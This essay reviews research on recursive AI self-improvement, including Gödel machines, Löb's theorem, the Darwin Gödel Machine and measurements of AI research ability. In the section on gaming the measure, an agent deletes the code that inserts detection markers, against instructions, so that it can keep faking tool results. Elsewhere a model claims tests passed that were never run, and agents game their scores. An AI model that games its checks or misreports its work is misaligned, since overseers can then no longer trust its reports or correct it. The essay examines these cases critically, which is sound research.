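A system that keeps every change that scores well on a test will keep some that passed by chance along with the real improvements. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to itself, of which 20 help and 980 make no difference. If the test passes 90% of the helpful changes and 5% of the useless ones, the system adopts 18 helpful changes and 49 useless ones. It records 67 successes, but almost three-quarters of those changes are useless. Passing the same test becomes weaker evidence of improvement as helpful changes get rarer. If only five of the 1,000 changes had helped, more than 90% of the adopted ones would be useless.

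The problem is worse when a change can raise the score by exploiting a weakness in the test, because selection then favours that change. Song and colleagues had a model compare its own answers in pairs, then paired the winners again for the next round. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before, because a growing share of the remaining answers were ones the model overrated.

Marking programs can inflate the gains measured in research on self-correction. A program gives no credit if it cannot find the final answer in the model's text, for instance because the model ran out of space. If the second attempt ends in a readable answer, the score rises even when the solution is the same. Chen and colleagues examined 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 where unreadable answers were common, readability affected the scores more than changed answers did. In five smaller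 tests with two much larger models, changed answers had no net effect on scores, which still rose by as much as 27.5 points. Some of the modest gains in other studies may have the same cause.

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds face the same danger on a larger scale. A Chinese overview, Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), describes how they can learn the quirks of their practice tasks, or loopholes in the testing environment, and then do worse on unfamiliar code. A method called RRSI limits how much an agent changes at once and uses a critic to catch edits aimed at a particular benchmark. It scored up to 6 points higher than unrestricted changes on the practice tasks and up to 4.3 points higher on other benchmarks. Self-improvement does not always increase cheating. In another experiment, AIDE², the rate at which an agent gamed its score on one family of unseen tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although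 the process had not selected for this.

### What checking costs

Careful checking takes a lot of computation. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents 105 programming tasks and 89 command-line tasks, using two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. They counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their "RSI tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself rather than to do the tasks.

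Three of the six methods that Zhang and colleagues compared test candidate changes on recent tasks before adopting any. These three used more tokens on self-improvement than on the tasks themselves, and checking accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of that overhead. In one setting, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks. Zhang and colleagues had added this re-testing to adapt EvoSkill to a changing stream of tasks, so the figure may overstate the original method's overhead.

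In a much simpler method, the model read excerpts from its recent failures after every four tasks and revised a short note, which it consulted from then on. The agent used the note without any prior testing. This method equalled or beat the three elaborate ones in every setting, used 65.6% to 71% fewer tokens on average, and scored 4.7 points higher than an agent that never changed.

These results don't show that self-improvement can do without a verifier. The note-taking agent knew which tasks it had failed because it received the results of the benchmarks' own tests, which used none of its tokens. ReasoningBank, in which the model judges its own success, did slightly worse on average than the agent that never changed. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The trial was also short. Agents on the programming tasks had to start afresh after every 15 tasks,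 so an improvement that used many tokens had little time to produce enough benefit to justify them.

Smaller improvements also take more testing to detect. EvoSkill compared versions on two to four recent tasks, which is enough to reveal only a very large difference. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 75% success rate from a 70% one takes about 1,250 tasks per version, and an improvement half that size takes about four times as many. A system that has already made its big improvements will therefore need far more tasks to find out which of the small ones are real.

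## Systems that rewrite their own code or weights

A system that finds a fault in its own design has to fix it without breaking anything else. It can prove in advance that a change will help, or it can make the change, test the result and keep the versions that do well. Nearly all working systems rely on tests, but the idea of proof came first, and it shows what a guarantee of improvement would require.

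### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents the best-known design based on proof. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its surroundings and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, which its proofs may take for granted. They describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what it may assume about its environment, and its utility, or measure of success. In the typical case, utility is the expected total of all rewards r from the present moment until the end of the machine's life at time T:

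u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add only axioms and valid inferences, so no invalid proof can result.
2. These programs also write candidate replacements for the machine's software.
3. The searcher looks for a proof of one theorem: that running a given replacement at a stated time yields more utility than leaving the software alone.
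4. If it finds the proof before that time, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its software alone, it keeps searching and may find a better replacement later, so the proof has to show that switching now beats waiting. Schmidhuber calls a change that passes this test "globally optimal", but it is optimal only relative to the axioms and the search. The machine may still miss an excellent rewrite because it can't prove the rewrite is good. The design needs no separate program for improving the improver, since the value of a replacement already includes its effect on all later rewrites.

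The search can be very slow. The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length n gets about 1/Kⁿ of the time, so finding it takes around Kⁿ times as long as running it. With ten instructions and a program of length 20, that factor is 10²⁰. A computer that carries out a billion steps a second would need about 3,000 years to reach such a program, even if the program ran in a single step. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can replace its slow searcher early on, but it must first find a proof that this would help.

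The second difficulty is that most useful changes can't be proved to help. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about such changes either. That is hard to accept, because engineers adopt unproved changes every day and keep those that work. His axioms include probability theory, so a proof could show that a change is likely to help, but somebody would first have to write down true axioms about how the environment responds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool could help the agent or confuse it, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody has axioms for that.

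### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose the machine is evaluating a successor that will also prove theorems and act on them. To approve it, the machine has to show that actions based on the successor's proofs will be good. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this surprisingly hard.

Let S be the machine's system of axioms and rules. One would like S to prove, for every statement A, "if S proves A, then A is true". Löb's theorem says that S can prove this only for the statements A that it can prove anyway. The argument runs like this:

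1. Suppose S proves "if A is provable, then A".
2. Using Gödel's methods, construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then A".
3. If L is provable, then S can prove L and can also prove that L is provable. Together these give A, so A is provable. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then A is provable".
4. Combining this with the first step, S proves "if L is provable, then A". But that is L itself, so S has proved L.
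5. S can now verify that L is provable, and A follows.

S has proved A without using any evidence about A. If A is "0 = 1", then a system that proves that all of its own proofs are correct also proves that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that all of its own proofs are correct, even if they are.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) adapts examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff to show what this means for a machine. A machine is allowed to act once it has established a statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system S, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine can conclude that A is provable in S but not that A is true, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it can predict exactly how the check will turn out.

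This is a serious problem when a system builds a more capable successor, because the successor is meant to find proofs its parent couldn't, so the parent can't check them all in advance. A parent can justify trusting a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation has to be weaker in this respect than the last. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes how the strongest repairs make the system inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead an agent to put off a task for ever because it always trusts its successors to do it.

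People who work on the obstacle mostly want to keep a long series of rewrites safe. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. Tests leave some risk at every step, which accumulates over the series. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a serious, unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one such fault in 100 rewrites is 63%.

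### Replies to the obstacle

The simplest reply is to let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. Weaver points out that the machine can then use its assistant's report. But this doesn't work in every case, because the machine may be able to show that each statement in an infinite list is provable and still be unable to prove the general statement that covers them all.

Weaver's solution is to call a statement "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. The system has a rule that every true statement is assertible, but not the converse. It can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and Weaver shows that it proves no false statements of arithmetic as long as its axioms are true. A machine could use this if its permissions referred to assertible statements. But it would be affirming something weaker than truth, and it is unclear how much such a guarantee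 is worth.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. It offers two logics that avoid the problem. An agent could also give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses "heuristic estimators", which draw conclusions from arguments that later arguments can overturn. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to these, so such a system might be able to trust itself, though the paper calls this only plausible.

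*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that requires a more modest proof. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can change its own rules while it runs. A person, a language model or a search program may propose a change, but a small trusted program called a gate admits it only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof that the change extends the language without altering the results of existing programs. One accepted change made a number act as a multiplication, so that "(2 3 4)" gave 24 while "(+ 1 2)" still gave 3. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The system can also change the gate's policy if the change passes another gate one level up.

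These proofs show that a change does no harm of a specified kind, not that it is an improvement. That makes them much easier to obtain than proofs of improvement, and they may be more valuable for a system that rewrites itself thousands of times. But they require a precise description of what must not change, which exists for a programming language but not for a property such as "gives sound advice".

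Designers could also keep part of the system off limits to its own rewriting. A comment on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about designing agents whose properties survive self-modification, proposes assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm is fixed, and says an AI could still become very powerful beneath it. Developers of today's systems have mostly kept such a part fixed already, usually for practical reasons.

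### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, started with a single coding agent built around a language model. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and the editing tool could only replace a whole file at a time. The agent's task was to improve its own scaffold. Each round went as follows:

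1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive and attempts another 50, and the best agents get further tests.

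The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent with score α and n working children gets a weight of

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Every agent has some chance of being chosen unless it reaches a perfect score.

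Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. That was comparable to the best verified human-designed open-source agent, but below the best commercial ones. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to pick the best one.

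The Polyglot figure comes from the same 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, which favours an agent that was lucky on those tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain of 16.5 points is still substantial, but it is nearly a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks.

Further runs, each with one part of the method removed or changed, show where the gains came from.

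| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

In the third row, the starting agent makes every change, so agents get better at programming but never work on the next version. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Recursion, in the sense of a better agent making better changes, accounts for the rest, roughly 40% of the gain. In the full system, 51% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the third row.

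This is some of the most direct evidence that a system can become better at improving itself, but it isn't strong. On Polyglot, the difference between 38% and 28% is five tasks out of 50. The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, so its score wasn't just luck. A two-week SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, against $10,000 for the versions with no archive or a fixed improver. Much of this was spent on testing, since at $350 to test an agent on 60 tasks, the 41 or so agents that worked would account for about $14,000.

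### Whether the gains carried over

An agent could score well on a benchmark by adapting to its quirks, so the researchers tested the best agents with other models and on other tasks.

| Best agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
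| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. This seems right for the agent developed on SWE-bench, which did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed there. But the Polyglot agent gained only a little over one point with either Claude model, which is hardly evidence of general improvement. It had evolved with o3-mini, and its new tools and procedures may mostly have made up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

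The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also show how much depends on the model. It scored no higher than its predecessor, the model used during the run, in the starting scaffold, but it scored 59.5% in the evolved one, compared with its predecessor's 50%. Those extra points came from people at Anthropic training a better model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do.

The system could change the agent's tools and procedures, but not the language model's weights, the model that diagnosed failures, the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers kept the search procedure fixed because improving it too might have required exponentially more computing. They don't know whether the gains would have continued beyond 80 rounds.

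### Gaming the measure

In a separate run, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points, depending on how well it avoided such imitation and whether it used its tools throughout. In 150 rounds, one line of agents legitimately reached 1.67 through changes such as removing invented results from the text.

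Another agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could go on inventing results undetected. The researchers had already hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, because this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

The researchers discovered the trick by reading the changes. The agent's score gave no sign of it, and the selection rule would have ranked this agent best. Every agent in the archive has a record of its ancestry and edits, so such a change can be traced, but someone has to check the record. Checking becomes harder as the edits get longer and more numerous.

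### The successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that benchmark scores are a poor guide to this second ability, which they call metaproductivity. An agent's score may not match the quality of its descendants. Their system therefore chooses which agents to develop further by the performance of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This better measures the capacity for recursive improvement, but takes longer because an agent must first have descendants.

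Other systems can change more of themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, rather than between rounds of testing. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while that program is running. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and a later system called Hyperagents can also modify the procedure they use to make modifications, and that this has brought gains in more than one field. These two systems go further than the Darwin Gödel Machine in letting the improver itself change.

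The test is usually the last part that designers let a system rewrite, because an agent that can rewrite its own test can raise its score by making the test easier. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators change along with its agents, in controlled stages. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe these stages as a way to keep the measure stable enough to guide the search. In AIDE², the agent gamed its score less often after improving itself, but a good deal of cheating remained.

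### Changing the weights

A model can read and edit its scaffold line by line, but the effects of directly changing a few thousand of its weights would be hard to predict. Systems that improve their own weights therefore mostly do it through training, by producing or selecting the examples the next version learns from.

Liu and colleagues describe several such methods. In STaR, a model works through problems, and its developers train it on the filtered results. SPIN trains a model by having it play against earlier versions of itself. In Absolute Zero, the model also invents its own practice problems, which a computer can check by running code. R-Zero improves two models together, with one setting challenges for the other to solve. GENOME, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang discuss, is closer to breeding because it applies evolutionary operations directly to small sets of additional weights.

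In all of these systems, the change carries over to the next version. But the learning procedure usually stays the same, as it did in AlphaZero.

Retraining weights also carries a risk of model collapse, which changing scaffolds doesn't. When developers train each generation of a model on text that earlier generations wrote, rare kinds of text gradually disappear and the output becomes more uniform. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work in which even a tiny share of such text stopped larger training sets from helping. Checking answers by running code gives some protection because it keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but it doesn't by itself keep the right answers varied.

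### Whether a system has to understand itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that such loops level off because the models can't examine themselves well enough. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He thought machines below a critical size would produce only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could produce ever more capable ones. His self-copying machine had two parts, a constructor and a tape describing the whole machine.

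A system can produce a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. It uses one description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. Programmers use this trick to write programs that print their own code. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises it by showing that, for any computation on a program's code, there is a program that performs that computation on its own code.

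Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself and can modify any part of itself, and they prove it equivalent, in a specified sense, to Schmidhuber's machine. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. Schmidhuber had anticipated results of this kind, arguing that they concern infinitely many cases, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

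They also hypothesize that a system can sustain self-improvement without outside help only if it has a sufficiently complete description of itself and can use it. They acknowledge that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't establish this, and they find no evidence that present language models meet the condition.

A model with access to its own weights would have a complete description of itself but might not understand it well enough to learn anything useful. Improvement doesn't always require understanding, since AI developers regularly improve models whose inner workings they can't explain. Self-knowledge would probably make a system's search for improvements more efficient by directing it to changes that are likely to work, but a system with good tests and enough computing power could probably improve without it.

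### Natural and intentional selection

Lovelock expected intentional selection to replace natural selection, and the Gödel machine comes closest to this. It makes a change only after proving that the change is worth making. But it finds its proofs by searching through enormous numbers of candidates, nearly all of them useless.

The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the two kinds of selection. Its variations are intentional, since a model proposes fixes based on records of failures, but the proposals are unreliable. The system discarded almost half of the new agents because they could no longer edit code. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage.

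The version without an archive comes close to testing whether deliberate repair works without selection. A model diagnosed each fault and the agent carried out the repair, but every modified agent that still worked became the next parent, whatever its score. This raised the result on SWE-bench from 20% to 23% and didn't improve it on Polyglot. With the same kind of diagnosis plus an archive and selection by score, the gains were 30 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and models that are better at predicting the effects of a change should need less selection.

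## How much AI research AI can do

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own scaffold, but people had trained its language model, chosen its benchmarks and designed its search. To take over that work, an AI would have to do AI research. A research project has roughly six parts: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running and debugging it, interpreting the results, and deciding what to do next. By the middle of 2026, AI agents could do most of the coding and running on their own. They were much worse at designing experiments and at recognising when an approach had failed. How well they choose questions is less clear, because people chose the question in all the main tests.

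### Writing code and running experiments

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. These numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster. But the test stayed the same, so the models got much better at this kind of work within a year.

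Agents can also deal with breakdowns. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. The company says this would normally take two to three days of work.

A company will pick its best stories, but outside researchers have seen agents cope with similar trouble. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research projects and six days for each. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when a missing system directory kept crashing four rented machines, the agent using them found and fixed the problem. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made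 predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Code that passes tests may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, looked at code changes by recent agents that had passed SWE-bench's tests. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those changes.

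OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The newsletter Latent Space had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, leaving the scientific benchmarks to others. It placed the model in a new class that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Its writers also report that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI sees the model as the automated research intern he had wanted, though an intern usually works on a question that somebody else has set.

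### Research with a score to improve

Some AI research amounts to improving a number, such as the time it takes to train a model. An agent can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever helps. METR tested this ability in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems. Every agent did better than human experts when given two hours, but with eight hours the experts overtook the best agent, and they kept improving rapidly with more time. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the reference solution, but agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as people did, and a few were excellent.

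Newer agents can work for much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Results were scored from 0%, which meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, to 100%, which meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

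A laboratory choosing whether to spend money on researchers or agents needs to know which would make more progress for the same cost. METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which it makes as much progress as people would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR estimated the human effort behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most prolific told METR how long they had spent on six of their improvements, which came to about 14 hours for each 1% of speedup. A broader estimate, which used a language model to judge the effort behind every contribution, gave about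 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This leaves out much of the time people spent reading, chatting and thinking, so the true cost is probably higher.

METR then had six models start from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each run cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the use of 32 chips. The gains recorded in the agents' logs were too large, because training times vary from run to run and some of the versions they kept had only been faster by chance. When METR timed the programs again, it found no gain from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

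The horizon depends heavily on what one assumes human progress costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". METR thinks a better scaffold would make the agents cheaper to run but would probably not improve their best results.

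The contest's maintainer reviewed the main changes by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those acceptable changes account for only 50% to 60% of the speedup. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by measuring how long each training step took. But the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs", and some changes were too closely fitted to the contest, such as stopping the training at the first check that reached the target.

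### Why agents find easy gains and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this pattern with a simple model. Improvements are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, but slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money, but it can reach only the lower part of the tree. Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach, h the money spent on humans and a the money spent on agents. If r and s are the rates at which humans and agents find unpicked apples, then

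apples left = λe^(−rh − sa) + (1 − λ)e^(−rh)

The part with λ counts the low apples, which both can pick. The part with 1 − λ counts the high ones, and spending on agents doesn't reduce it.

Suppose that the agent can reach 40% of the apples and that s is 1 and r is 0.1 for every $1,000 spent, so the agent finds low apples ten times as fast as a person does. Starting from a full tree, each would pick the following shares alone:

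| Money spent | Agent alone | Human alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $5,000. Running a second copy doesn't help, because it can reach only the same apples. The best plan here is to spend about $1,800 on the agent and the rest on people. With a $10,000 budget, this plan picks 71% of the apples, compared with 63% for people alone. The agent gives a one-off gain, after which progress returns to the human rate until a more capable agent can reach higher apples.

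The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. Cunningham (2026) writes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Few tasks need only a bigger budget for an agent to succeed, so extra money soon stops helping.

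The limit may be less sharp than the model implies. In METR's NanoGPT runs, newer AI models kept finding gains after thousands of dollars of spending, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly equal amount. Returns diminished steeply, but they don't seem to reach a fixed point beyond which an agent finds nothing. The model also leaves out people who use AI as a tool and the possibility that a human discovery lets an agent find improvements it couldn't find before.

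It is also unclear how difficult an improvement agents can find. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how much human work an agent could match on such a problem in March 2026 range from about a week to about a month. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the NanoGPT record by 1.5%, which equals about three working days at 16 hours of human work for each 1%. But other agents had already contributed to the record it started from, so some of the easier improvements were gone.

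### Questions without a score

Much of AI research has no score to improve, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Some developers test their systems on this kind of research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the threshold for acceptance at a workshop. But acceptance involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

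Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and web access.

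The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They found the literature reviews impressive, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up the ambitious ones too soon. The personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods, but it got some positive results from the first after five hours and never returned to the others. The other agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

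The agents reported their findings honestly. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the personas agent ran a test that overturned its own main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found five false reports from subagents, the helpers to which the agents delegated tasks, and the agents had caught all five. They were weaker at responding to criticism. An AI reviewer in the scaffold rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although each still had more than half of its model budget.

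These results suggest that AI can recognise poor research more easily than it can produce good research. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, as in Li's test of error detection.

The researchers repeated the experiment on tables, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, without reserving enough to test its best idea properly. It did find real data of the right kind, but its paper contained no new contribution either.

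Two questions and a few runs are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though it would take a large bias to explain such low scores. Several of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited what the model could do in frontier AI research. They did ask it to improve their scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single run without fixing the main problems.

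### Research taste

Researchers often call the missing ability "research taste", meaning a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tried to measure part of it using 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a step that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64%.

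Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to ordinary work, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's steps were detours. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments, but it comes from a judge that may favour suggestions like its own.

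People also disagree about how much taste matters. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue in the Anthropic article that flashes of insight rarely drive AI progress. They say most of it comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are good at this. The history of NanoGPT partly supports them. METR (2026) sorted 77 records by how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a 21-fold speedup out of 31-fold in total. Since speedups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5.

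But many of the ideas behind these easy gains came from people working elsewhere. One record became 30% faster by adopting a newly released software library, which was simple only because others had built it. Such imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speedup. An agent without taste could keep importing discoveries as long as someone else was making them. A lack of taste might therefore hardly slow progress in a given month but matter a great deal over a decade, especially if AI had replaced the people whose ideas it was importing.

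Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four records were shallow or moderate, though METR notes that recent human records were not very different. One of the agents found that a setting in the program had no effect, which people had missed for months.

### How much faster people work with AI

An AI that can't do research alone may still make researchers more productive. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large, mature open-source projects. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk on the trial, each developer completed about 16 tasks from their normal work, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, believing it had made them roughly 20% faster.

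METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

These figures probably understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't say how long each had taken.

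METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each participant uses AI for all tasks or for none. The trials so far measured software development, which is only part of AI research.

### What surveys and code counts leave out

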